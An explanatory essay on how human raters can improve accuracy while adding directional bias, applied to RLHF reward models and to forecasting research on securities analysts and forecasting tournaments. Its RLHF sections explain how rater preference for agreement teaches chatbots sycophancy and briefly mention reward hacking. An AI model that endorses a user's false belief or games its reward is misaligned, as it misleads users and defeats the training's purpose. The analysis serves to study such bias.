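# Directional bias from human evaluators who improve average accuracy

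## Bias, noise and the use of human ratings in AI training

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the company adjusts its model to write more answers like the ones picked. Some of those picks are mistakes. A rater whose mistakes keep favouring the same kind of answer has a directional bias, even if she is right more often than the automatic method she replaced. Securities analysts and sales managers have a reputation for making forecasts that are more accurate than a computer's but still lean optimistic. If the people who rate AI answers have a similar bias, the models learn it.

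Suppose Dana judges 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer that agrees with a user's stated belief and one that contradicts it. Someone has already checked the facts, and the user is right in 50 pairs and wrong in 50. A simple program, such as one that counts the words an answer shares with an encyclopedia article, judges the same pairs and gets 30 wrong. It picks an answer that falsely agrees 15 times and one that falsely contradicts 15 times. Dana gets only 20 wrong, but 18 of them are false agreements. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives 18 or more heads about once in 5,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for Dana's imbalance.

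(The even split matters. Had the user been wrong in all 100 pairs, every possible mistake would have been a false agreement, and the program's mistakes would have looked exactly as one-sided as Dana's.)

The lean can be measured by scoring each false agreement +1, each false contradiction −1 and each correct pick 0, then averaging over the 100 pairs. Dana's average is +0.16 and the program's is 0. This average signed error is the *bias* of a set of judgments. Another thousand pairs from Dana would give a more precise estimate of her bias but would not reduce it. *Noise* is scatter that carries no information about the thing judged, as when Dana is tired or guesses on a pair she doesn't follow, and would choose differently tomorrow. Noise that is independent between judgments averages out as judgments accumulate. *Directional skew* is bias toward one identifiable kind of answer or outcome,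 in Dana's case agreement with the user.

"More accurate" and "less biased" are therefore separate claims. Accuracy here depends on the total number of mistakes, which is 20 for Dana and 30 for the program. Bias depends on how many mistakes are left after those in opposite directions cancel, which is 16 for Dana and 0 for the program. Average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, combines bias and noise, so a fall in one can hide a rise in the other. The program's zero applies only to bias about agreement. The program could still lean heavily toward long answers, and nobody would know until they sorted its mistakes by length.

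*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), which describes a test for AI assistants that serve groups of people, uses an AI judge whose errors were one-sided on some criteria. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of judgments, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. On the criteria for whether a response used the right facts, it never gave credit that the majority had refused, but it withheld credit in 14.2% of the cases where the majority had granted it, typically because the response paraphrased the fact. The overall agreement rate doesn't show the direction of these errors. The paper treats the judge's scores as conservative but safe for ranking systems against each other. That is reasonable if the systems paraphrase about equally often, but a system that paraphrased more than its rivals would lose more credit.

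### From a choice to a trained model

The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a system trained on a hand-written reward formula may collect the reward without doing what the task was meant to achieve. They add that people can often say which of two behaviours they prefer even when they could not specify or demonstrate the right one.

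Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he has revised up to late 2026, describes the standard training sequence. A developer starts with a model that only continues text. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one such model named George W. Bush and then produced unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The developer first trains the model on examples of questions with answers, so that it learns to reply. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the one she prefers. Some interfaces also let her record how strongly she prefers it, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a win and a loss before training, so strong and slight preferences are treated the same.

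A few tens of thousands of such comparisons are enough to fit a *reward model*, which is usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for any prompt and answer. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices relate to scores. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

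Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding five points to every answer changes none of them. A rater's generosity toward every answer therefore cancels within each pair and does no harm here, but a bias toward a trait that only one of the answers has does not cancel. Suppose a whole pool of raters chooses as Dana does. When the user is right, they pick the answer that agrees with the user 96% of the time, which under the formula means a lead of about 3.2 points. When the user is wrong, they pick the answer that contradicts the user 64% of the time, a lead of about 0.6 points. The simplest scores that reproduce both figures put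 true answers 1.9 points above false ones and add a bonus of 1.3 points for agreeing. A falsehood the user already believed would then score higher than the truth if it were subtle enough to lose less than 1.3 points for being false. More ratings from the same pool would make the estimate of this bonus more precise but would not remove it.

In the last stage, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure shifts the model toward answers that scored well. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method others followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for this stage. The procedure maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the distance between the current model and the one it started from. The distance is based on the probabilities that the two models give to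 the same answers. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point, even when moving further away would raise the score.

The penalty exists because the score only approximates what people want. But the penalty depends only on how far the model drifts, so it restrains drift toward flattery and toward accuracy in the same way. Training can also amplify a bias that was small in the ratings, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism mathematically.

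### Who does the rating in 2026

Contractors do much of the work. OpenAI alone has thousands of them, according to Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers, counts about 30,000 people working on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Experts can earn high pay, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. The workforce also includes professionals dealing with layoffs, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees who cannot find other work, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

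Human raters do more than choose between two answers. A former journalist whom 凤凰网 calls Katya spent hours on each task, inventing a question that a user might ask, writing the ideal reply and listing the criteria that made it ideal. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. On a later project, she graded a chatbot's conversations with real users on tone and on how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

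Users also rate answers, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products, and ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they preferred. Lambert cautions that companies sometimes use these clicks for training and sometimes only to compare models. Users are judging replies to their own questions, and often to their own opinions, whereas Katya was judging replies to strangers. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also choose between the answers. His concern is *sycophancy*, which means endorsing a user's mistaken belief.

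In some areas, automated checks have replaced human raters. A program can run a piece of code or compare a mathematical result with the known one, and developers now train heavily on such checks. 凤凰网 points out that few other activities can be tested this way, since no program can establish that a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. For those activities, a model often judges the work instead of a person, sometimes using a checklist of criteria. Price explains a lot of this. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and a model's at less than a cent. Whether a model can soundly replace human raters depends on the task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, devised a statistical test for when a model may stand in for human annotators. They tried it with six models on ten datasets and found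 that the models sometimes passed.

The two sources are also less distinct than a contract would suggest. Cox reported the firing of contractors who had used AI to do their work, so some data sold as human judgment reflects a model's biases.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", and data from models is the reverse. The half about models fits a study of exam marking that 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, reported for China's Science and Technology Daily. A Cambridge-led team had three AI models mark 761 undergraduate essays. Each model gave the same essay almost exactly the same mark at different times, so there was very little noise. Yet the marks matched the human examiners' degree class only about half the time, and longer essays with more complex sentences got higher marks. The models also marked strong essays a few points too low and weak ones a few points too high.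 Those errors could average out to near zero across a mix of strong and weak essays, which is a good reason to sort errors by the kind of work before averaging them.

The claim that people are less biased than models deserves more suspicion. It comes with no figure, and the same book warns that human preferences favour long answers and agreement with the user. Human raters can be less biased than a model judge and still be biased enough to affect how a chatbot behaves.

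### Mistakes and differences in values

Many of the choices raters make have no right answer, so the idea of rater error does not apply to them. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with a choice between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, which depends on the reader's taste. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that a true reward function may not exist where people can judge an output only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. Without one, bias in the sense of an average signed error is undefined, because there is no true value to subtract. Raters who disagree about a fact cannot all be right, but when they disagree about the poems, the developer may learn something real about what different people want.

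Most answers have both factual content and a tone. A user panicking about tomorrow's presentation might get one brisk reply and one warm reply. A rater who always chooses the warm one has a consistent preference and has made no mistake. But if the warm reply also assures the user that a figure on her slides is correct when it is known to be false, a rater who picks that reply as the more accurate one has made an error.

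Style can affect which answers people prefer even when they judge the answers equally accurate. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants reviewed annotations of ableist language, some written by a person and some by an AI. They agreed with each annotator about equally often on individual sentences, but when asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's, 23.4% chose the person's, and the rest had no preference. The authors attributed the difference to style and structure. It was reasonable for participants to like tidy formatting, but a developer would be wrong to treat their preferences as evidence of correctness.

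An auditor can't tell which of these has happened from a preference record alone, because it shows only which of two answers the rater preferred, and both may be false. To count errors, the auditor needs *reference answers*, whose correctness someone has established independently of the raters being tested. Written instructions are a weaker standard. If the buyer asked for short answers and a rater keeps choosing long ones, she has departed from the instructions but may have made no factual mistake, so the departure is worth recording separately.

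### The question in three parts

Whether human raters improve average accuracy depends on what would replace them. A lawyer who notices that an answer relies on an overturned ruling removes an error that a word-counting program would never catch, but a model judge might also catch it for less than a cent.

Even when human evaluators improve average accuracy, the remaining errors may lean in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which answers that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred. This shows a pull toward agreement but does not by itself show error, because users are often right.

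The effect of a lean also depends on whether raters share it. If Dana favours agreement and her colleague favours contradiction to the same degree, their biases offset each other in the pooled data and behave like noise, but if everyone favours agreement, hiring more people doesn't reduce the bias. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an example of each situation, from an experiment in which annotators checked labels that an AI had already filled in. Annotators with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors, and sceptics changed more labels that had been correct, so the net lean would depend on who was in the pool. This is the weaker finding, because more than half of the annotators skipped the attitude survey. When the researchers required annotators to supply a correction for every label they marked as wrong, they corrected significantly less and missed more errors. The extra work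 pushed the group toward accepting the AI's labels. Bonuses for the top performers made no meaningful difference.

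## How to split an evaluator's error into bias, noise and information

The word-counting program had no bias about agreement and would give the same verdicts if run again, yet it made more mistakes than Dana because shared words reveal little about whether an answer is true. An account of an evaluator's error therefore needs terms for bias, noise and information. The algebra is short, and economists worked out most of it to grade forecasts.

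### Squared bias plus variance

Take a set of judgments about things whose true values someone knows. Each judgment has an error $e$, which is the judgment minus the truth, and the average of these errors is the bias, $b$. Any single error is then the bias plus a leftover: $e = b + (e - b)$. Squaring both sides gives

$$e^2 = b^2 + 2b(e - b) + (e - b)^2$$

Now average over the whole set. The first term is the same for every judgment, so it stays $b^2$. The middle term disappears, because the leftovers are deviations from their own average and so sum to zero. The average of the last term is the variance of the errors, meaning their average squared distance from their own average. Hence

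$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \text{variance}$$

Each of Dana's mistakes counts as +1 or −1, so each squared mistake is 1, and 20 mistakes in 100 pairs give an MSE of 0.20. Her bias of 0.16, squared, contributes 0.0256 of that, and variance contributes the other 0.1744. Bias makes up only 13% of her MSE even though 18 of her 20 mistakes are in the same direction. The program's MSE is 0.30, all of it variance.

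Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) used this split to grade business forecasts in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. They pointed out that a biased forecast can have a smaller MSE than an unbiased one, although removing a forecast's bias always lowers its MSE if nothing else changes.

Variance can come from missing information as well as from noise, and the two-part formula does not separate them. The program's variance came from what it could not detect, while Dana's came partly from what she could not detect and partly from tiredness and guessing.

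### Adding a term for information

De Silva and Thesmar (2021), in *Noise in Expectations*, separate them by comparing a human forecaster with a benchmark forecast. Their forecasters are securities analysts predicting company earnings, and the benchmark is a statistical prediction from public data. Suppose the actual earnings are

$$y = x + z + \varepsilon$$

$x$ is the best prediction from the public data, $z$ is what the analyst's additional information contributes, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that neither source predicts. The benchmark forecast is $x$, so it misses both $z$ and $\varepsilon$. Because these are uncorrelated, its MSE is the variance of $z$ plus the variance of $\varepsilon$.

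The analyst's forecast is $g + z + \eta$. She reads the public data in her own way, which gives $g$ where the best reading would give $x$. She adds what she alone knows, and some random scatter, $\eta$, gets in as well. Subtracting the actual earnings leaves an error of $(g - x) + \eta - \varepsilon$. The $z$ has dropped out, because she knew it. Her MSE is therefore the average of $(g - x)^2$, plus the variance of $\eta$, plus the variance of $\varepsilon$. Putting the two results together gives

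$$\text{MSE}_{\text{human}} = \text{MSE}_{\text{benchmark}} - \underbrace{\text{var}(z)}_{\text{information advantage}} + \underbrace{\text{average of }(g-x)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\text{var}(\eta)}_{\text{noise}}$$

Suppose the benchmark has no bias or noise and its MSE is 100. The analyst has additional information that lowers her MSE by 80. She also reads the public data 4 units too optimistically every time, which adds 4² = 16, and her noise adds another 16. Her MSE is 100 − 80 + 16 + 16 = 52, about half the benchmark's. Without the additional information, it would be 132. She is therefore more accurate than the benchmark on average, even though she is consistently too optimistic.

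Measuring these terms doesn't require knowing what the analyst knew. De Silva and Thesmar use the public data to predict both the actual earnings and the analyst's forecast. The average squared gap between the two predictions is the bias term. They then subtract each prediction from what it predicted, which leaves $z + \eta$ for the forecast and $z + \varepsilon$ for the earnings. These remainders share only $z$, so their covariance (the average of their product, since both average zero) equals the information advantage. The variance of the forecast's remainder, minus that covariance, is the noise.

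### What the identity assumes

The method depends on the benchmark being as good as the public data allow. If a weak benchmark leaves public information unused, the method can count that information as the human's special knowledge when she has only read the accounts. De Silva and Thesmar used machine-learning forecasts partly for this reason. An audit that compared a lawyer's ratings with a word-counting program's would overstate the lawyer's special knowledge in the same way.

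The forecaster must also have all the information that the benchmark uses, and her noise must be unrelated to everything she knows.

De Silva and Thesmar say their most restrictive assumption is that the analyst is unbiased about her private information, so that she adds exactly $z$ in the formula. If she instead reacted 25% too strongly to that information and added $1.25z$, her MSE in the example above would rise by 5, from 52 to 57. But the method would then give an information advantage of 100 instead of the true 80, and noise of 41 instead of the true 16. The bias term would stay at 16. The total would still be right, but the method would count a systematic overreaction as extra knowledge and extra noise.

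They tried relaxing the assumption, which required two new ones. One was that the number of analysts following a firm is unrelated to the analysts' private information, and they were not confident that it holds. With it, they found overreaction to private information at longer horizons. This gap matters when looking for directional skew, because experts are hired for their private knowledge and their enthusiasm is likely to affect how they use it. A sales manager who has just met a keen customer has information the software lacks, and may give it too much weight.

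Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, also object that the set-up treats private information as a separate amount added to public information, which rules out cases where the meaning of one depends on the other. For example, news that a firm has lost a customer might matter much more if its accounts show that it is deep in debt than if they are healthy. They note that the method also needs an accurate estimate of the best public prediction, which nobody observes directly. They still regard the two approaches as complementary and the empirical conclusions as similar.

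The identity can still be useful for ratings, but these limitations make its split between information and noise less reliable than the overall comparison of accuracy, which needs only the forecasts and the outcomes.

### Why the better judge can supply worse data

In the example, the benchmark is unbiased and has an error variance of 100. The analyst adjusts the benchmark, and her forecasts have a bias of 4 and an error variance of 36 (16 from noise and 20 from what nobody could foresee). She is the better choice for anyone who needs one forecast. But an investor who holds shares in many firms might care only about their average earnings. If errors are independent across firms, averaging over $n$ firms divides each variance by $n$ but does not change the bias. The benchmark's MSE becomes $100/n$ and the analyst's becomes $16 + 36/n$.

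| Judgments averaged | Unbiased benchmark | Adjusted forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 52 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 4 | 17.44 |
| 100 | 1 | 16.36 |

The analyst is more accurate than the benchmark on a single firm but less accurate when averaged over many. Their averages have equal MSE at four firms. At 25, the analyst's MSE is more than four times the benchmark's, and adding more firms cannot bring it below 16.

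Fitting a reward model is more like the investor's problem than like choosing one forecast, because it pools so many comparisons that hardly any single choice matters. A fact that a rater doesn't know about one answer is unlikely to matter for the next, so errors from missing information mostly average out, but a shared preference for agreement does not.

The tie comes at the difference between the two variances divided by the squared bias, here 64/16. With a bias of 1 it would come at 64 judgments, and with a bias of 0.1 at 6,400. A bias too small for anyone to notice in a single judgment can therefore decide which source is better at the scale of a training set. (The relevant number is how many comparisons bear on the trait in question, which may be far fewer than the whole set.)

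The example assumes independent errors, but even an unbiased source can have correlated ones. If the benchmark's errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the MSE of its average would never fall below 20, however many firms the investor added, and the analyst would be more accurate at every $n$. Correlated errors are a serious worry when many people judge the same item. A hundred raters who have all missed the overturned ruling won't discover it by pooling their votes. De Silva and Thesmar found something similar among analysts, whose noise shrank as more of them covered a firm but did not seem to shrink to zero.

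The example also assumes that nobody knows the bias. If the investor knew that the analyst's estimates were 4 too high on average, he could subtract 4 from each, and her MSE would fall to $36/n$, which is lower than the benchmark's for any number of firms. In practice, much of the difficulty with a biased expert is measuring her bias.

### Bias that averages to zero

So far the analyst has been too high by the same amount every time, but real biases are rarely that uniform. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) follows the econometrician Henri Theil in distinguishing two kinds of bias. Mean bias is a general tendency to be too high or too low. Regression bias is a systematic failure to track the outcomes, as when forecasts are too high for low outcomes and too low for high ones.

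The AI models that marked undergraduate essays in the Cambridge-led study had something like regression bias, since they marked strong essays too low and weak ones too high. Suppose three essays deserve 50, 60 and 70, and a marker gives them 55, 60 and 65. The average error is zero, but the MSE is 16.7. None of that error is random, because doubling each mark and subtracting 60 would make all three correct.

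Mincer and Zarnowitz turned this idea into a formula. They fit a straight line that predicts the actual values from the forecasts, and call its slope $\beta$. If a forecast that is 10 units higher goes with an outcome that is 10 units higher on average, then $\beta = 1$ and there is no regression bias. The variance of the errors then splits in two:

$$\text{MSE} = (\text{mean error})^2 + (1 - \beta)^2\,\text{var}(\text{forecasts}) + (1 - R^2)\,\text{var}(\text{outcomes})$$

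The middle term is the regression bias. The last term is the error that would remain after the best straight-line correction, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that the line accounts for. In the essay example, $\beta$ is 2, the variance of the marks is 16.7, and the regression bias makes up the entire MSE.

They applied the formula to forecasts of US gross national product for the eleven years from 1953 to 1963, by forecasters they identified only by letters. Forecaster E's forecasts were about $11 billion too low on average, and this mean error made up 39% of E's MSE. Forecaster G's average forecast was within $2 billion of the actual average of $458 billion, so G had almost no mean bias to detect. Yet 55% of G's MSE was regression bias, because G's forecasts varied more than the outcomes justified. Eleven forecasts is a small sample, but G's slope differed from 1 by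 more than chance would easily explain.

Sorting errors by outcome can make an evaluator look biased when she has made no correctable mistake. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on certain days, and it rains on 70% of them. Her forecast was too low on each wet day and too high on each dry one, so she would count as biased if the description of regression bias in Fildes and colleagues were read literally. Mincer and Zarnowitz avoid this problem by predicting outcomes from forecasts rather than forecasts from outcomes. Tested that way, she shows no bias, because it rained on 70% of the days when she announced 70%.

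Bias can also depend on something other than the size of the forecast. Suppose raters score answers that agree with the user 5 points too high on health questions and 5 points too low on political ones, with equal numbers of each. Their overall bias is zero, so the two-part formula counts the whole effect as variance, where it looks like noise. De Silva and Thesmar's identity squares each predictable deviation before averaging, so the same effect adds 25 to the squared-bias term, provided the topic is part of the public data.

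The identity's result is more useful for AI training. A reward model receives the prompt along with the answer, so it can learn to reward agreement about health and contradiction about politics. These opposite biases cancel only when an auditor averages them across topics.

A group of forecasters can have an average error near zero even when its members are individually biased. Juodis and Kučinskas studied inflation forecasts made between 1968 and 2019 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey. The average error was between −0.01 and 0.11 percentage points, depending on how far ahead the forecasters were looking. Juodis and Kučinskas also estimated bias separately for each forecaster, including any tendency to overreact or underreact to particular kinds of news. This bias made up between 31% and 57% of the typical individual's MSE, and noise made up another 12% to 34%.

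### What improved forecasts in the intelligence tournaments

The evidence on how evaluators improve comes from a different kind of judgment, estimating the probability of political events. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments. Thousands of people took part through a team called the Good Judgment Project. They answered questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011 (it did not), and could revise their answers until the question closed. The organisers graded them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is therefore an MSE, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

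Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a model to find out why some groups of forecasters scored better than others. They illustrate its three parts with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%. If she sees the first toss, she should say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head. This variation is information because it is related to the outcome. If she also wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 0% or 60%, which averages 30%, and the extra five percentage points are bias. If she instead sees a toss from an unrelated game and mistakes it for the first toss, her forecasts will vary between 0% and 50%, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

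The model extends this to real events by assuming that an event happens when an underlying quantity is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading of that quantity. Bias is the average gap between her reading and the quantity, information is the covariance between the two, and noise is the variance of her reading minus that covariance. De Silva and Thesmar use the same subtraction.

To measure bias in a consistent direction, the researchers reworded the outcomes so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Otherwise, a forecaster who expected too much change would have given probabilities that were too high on some questions and too low on others, depending on the phrasing. Change happened on roughly a fifth of the questions, and most groups overestimated its chances.

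The tournaments tested three ways of improving forecasts. Training was a probability tutorial that advised people to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Teaming put people in groups where they could debate one another's forecasts. The organisers assigned people to training and teaming at random. The third method, talent tracking, selected the top 2% each year as "superforecasters", who worked together the next year. The table gives the results for forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The three middle columns show reductions in the expected Brier score, as percentages of the comparison group's score, and the last column shows what share of their total comes from the noise column.

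| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teaming, untrained people | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teaming, trained people | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
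| Superforecasters against trained teams | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 0.19 → 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

(Dividing up the credit takes some care, because the value of reducing noise depends on how much bias and information there already is. The researchers changed the three parts one at a time in all six possible orders and averaged the results.)

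The training tutorial was meant to remove biases, but it barely changed the bias that the model measures. Among people working alone, bias went from 0.46 to 0.45 on the model's scale, while noise fell from 0.91 to 0.70. The authors suspect that the tutorial helped people turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. Teaming was the only intervention that clearly reduced bias, and it also gave people more information. The superforecasters had the least noise and the most information of any group, and almost no average bias. But the organisers had picked them for their accuracy, and a noisy forecaster is unlikely to stay in the top 2%, so their results don't show what tracking would do for an ordinary person.

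"Noise" in this model includes more than random scatter. The model treats overconfidence as noise, although Mincer and Zarnowitz would class much of it as regression bias and correct it with a linear adjustment. It also gives each group a single figure for bias, so a person who always expects upheaval and a colleague who never does can both add to the group's noise. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term might include systematic effects, and they tested the model on simulated data to make this less likely. Even so, the shares in the table are probably better read as upper limits on how much of the improvement came from reducing purely random scatter.

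About ten days before a question closed, the superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams toward expecting no change. The authors guess that the superforecasters were trying to win the contest. Lowering a forecast from 5% to 0.5% slightly improves the score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is nearly always, and these small gains could decide who came first. If they are right, the contest gave its most accurate forecasters an incentive to bias their forecasts toward no change.

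### What averaging removes

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applied the same model to methods of combining many people's forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For forecasts made 30 days ahead by untrained people working alone, lower noise improved the Brier score by about 0.07, while added bias and lost information worsened it by about 0.02.

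Averaging can add bias because probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening and three people say 99%, 95% and 70%. Their average is 88%, because there was far more room to err downward than upward. The probit average avoids this by converting each probability to a point on an unbounded scale, averaging there and converting back, which gives 93% here. This method left the forecasters' original bias and information roughly unchanged. Larger crowds did not remove the plain average's bias toward 50%, and going from 5 forecasters to 75 brought only a small further gain.

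Some other methods did reduce bias. In prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, forecasts improved through lower bias, lower noise and better information, although the comparison covers only one year of the tournament.

Juodis and Kučinskas get a different split for inflation forecasts. One quarter ahead, the typical individual's MSE was 4.46 and the average forecast's was 1.99. Lower noise accounted for 62% of that improvement, but only 22% of the improvement three quarters ahead. In both cases the rest came from lower bias, for example when a forecaster who reacts too strongly to oil prices offsets one who reacts too weakly.

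Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the two models define bias. Juodis and Kučinskas estimate a separate bias for each forecaster, so leans in opposite directions count as bias that averaging removes. The tournament model has one bias for the whole group and can count the same leans as noise. Either way, averaging leaves the bias that all forecasters share. In the inflation survey, bias still made up 10% of the average forecast's MSE for the current quarter and 37.5% for a year ahead, where the forecasters as a group had reacted too little to the news.

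## What securities analysts' forecasts show

Most of the analysts in this research work for brokerage houses, which trade shares for investors and often help companies raise money. Each analyst follows a handful of companies, usually in one industry, and forecasts their earnings per share, meaning profit divided by the number of shares. The company later announces the actual figure, which serves as the reference answer. Researchers can compare decades of forecasts with these figures to check whether analysts are more accurate than a statistical forecast and whether their forecasts tend to be too high.

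Brokerage houses and company managers often prefer high forecasts. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, explain that a brokerage house earns commission when a forecast persuades someone to buy, and that few investors are willing to bet against a share, so gloomy forecasts bring in less business. If the house is also underwriting a company's new shares (selling them to the public for the company), optimism supports the price. Company managers like favourable coverage too, and they decide which analysts to talk to.

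But managers don't always want high forecasts. *The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2001) describes a pattern in which analysts start the year optimistic and then lower their estimates until the company can beat them. Ke and Yu (2006) note that some researchers assume managers prefer optimistic forecasts, while others assume they prefer pessimistic ones. Both could be true at different times of year, so measurements of a forecaster's bias may depend on when they are taken.

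### Optimism as the price of access

Analysts who care only about accuracy may still have a reason to be optimistic. *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (Lim, 2001) models analysts who accept some optimistic bias because it improves their access to managers, whose information helps analysts forecast. In this model, the forecasts with the smallest expected error are too high on average.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an analyst's error variance is 100 if managers tell her nothing, and each unit of optimism, $b$, buys enough access to reduce it by 8. Then

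$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + 100 - 8b$$

With no optimism, her MSE is 100. It reaches its minimum of 84 at $b = 4$, where optimism has added 16 in squared bias and removed 32 in variance. Beyond that point, more optimism adds more squared bias than it removes in variance, and at $b = 8$ her MSE is back to 100.

The result doesn't depend much on these numbers. Bias adds its square to the MSE, so a bias of 0.1 adds only 0.01, while the benefit is roughly proportional to the bias. A little optimism therefore improves accuracy if managers respond even weakly to it.

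In this example, an employer who ordered the analyst to be neutral would raise her MSE from 84 to 100. A reader who knew her bias could subtract it from her forecast and get an MSE of 68, as long as managers kept judging her by the published forecast.

Lim found that individual analysts' forecasts fit the model, with optimism varying predictably with the characteristics of the analyst and the company. This supports the model less than it seems to, because other explanations also predict optimism. *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?* discusses one, that analysts minimise the average size of their errors rather than the average square. Suppose a company earns $1 a share in nine years out of ten and loses $1 in the tenth. Its average earnings are $0.80, but forecasting $1 every year minimises the average size of the errors. An analyst who did this would be $0.20 too high on average, so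 her forecasts would be biased in the sense used here, but not because she wanted access to managers.

### What brokerage houses reward

Hong and Kubik tested whether optimism helps an analyst's career, using data on 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. They had no data on pay, so they tracked analysts' moves between prestigious houses and all the others. Each year, they classed ten houses as prestigious based on a magazine's poll of fund managers. For each company, they ranked the analysts covering it separately by accuracy and optimism, then combined each analyst's rankings across companies.

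The least accurate analysts were about 62% more likely than others to move down to a less prestigious brokerage house, and the most accurate were about 52% more likely to move up. After Hong and Kubik controlled for accuracy, the most optimistic tenth were still 38% less likely to move down and 90% more likely to move up. Only about 2.7% of experienced analysts at ordinary houses moved up each year, so a 90% increase raises the chance to roughly 5% a year. The most pessimistic tenth fared about the same as analysts in the middle.

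Conflicts of interest seemed to change these rewards. When an analyst covered shares that her own brokerage had underwritten, inaccuracy did less to push her down the hierarchy and optimism did more to protect her, though the statistical evidence for both differences was marginal. Inaccuracy also hurt analysts' careers less during the internet share boom of the late 1990s than it had before, but the evidence that optimism helped them more in those years is too weak to rely on.

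These are correlations, and optimistic analysts may have had other qualities that employers wanted, such as being good with clients. The effect on the workforce could be similar either way. If brokerage houses favor both accuracy and optimism when they promote, the analysts at the top will tend to be both accurate and optimistic, even if none of them deliberately raises a forecast.

Some analysts may publish numbers they don't believe. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?*, cite research in which analysts publicly issued overly optimistic recommendations to generate trades while privately giving fund managers useful information. That research concerns advice to buy or sell shares, but the same motive applies to earnings forecasts, so a published forecast may reveal less than the analyst knows.

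### Analysts against machines, one to three years ahead

De Silva and Thesmar compared analysts' forecasts with machine forecasts for non-financial US companies that reported earnings between 1990 and 2020. For each company, they took the median forecast that analysts issued within 45 days of the last annual results. The machine forecasts came from seven statistical methods, each trained on the previous five years of accounting and share-price data. They also trained versions that received the analysts' forecast as well.

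The table gives each forecast's MSE as a percentage of average squared earnings per share. A perfect forecast would score 0, and predicting zero earnings for every company would score 100.

| Forecast | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 11.0 | 36.7 | 42.4 |
| Same earnings as this year | 20.1 | 34.9 | 35.1 |
| Best machine without analysts' forecasts | 15.6 | 26.2 | 25.1 |
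| Best machine with analysts' forecasts | 9.7 | 24.2 | 24.3 |

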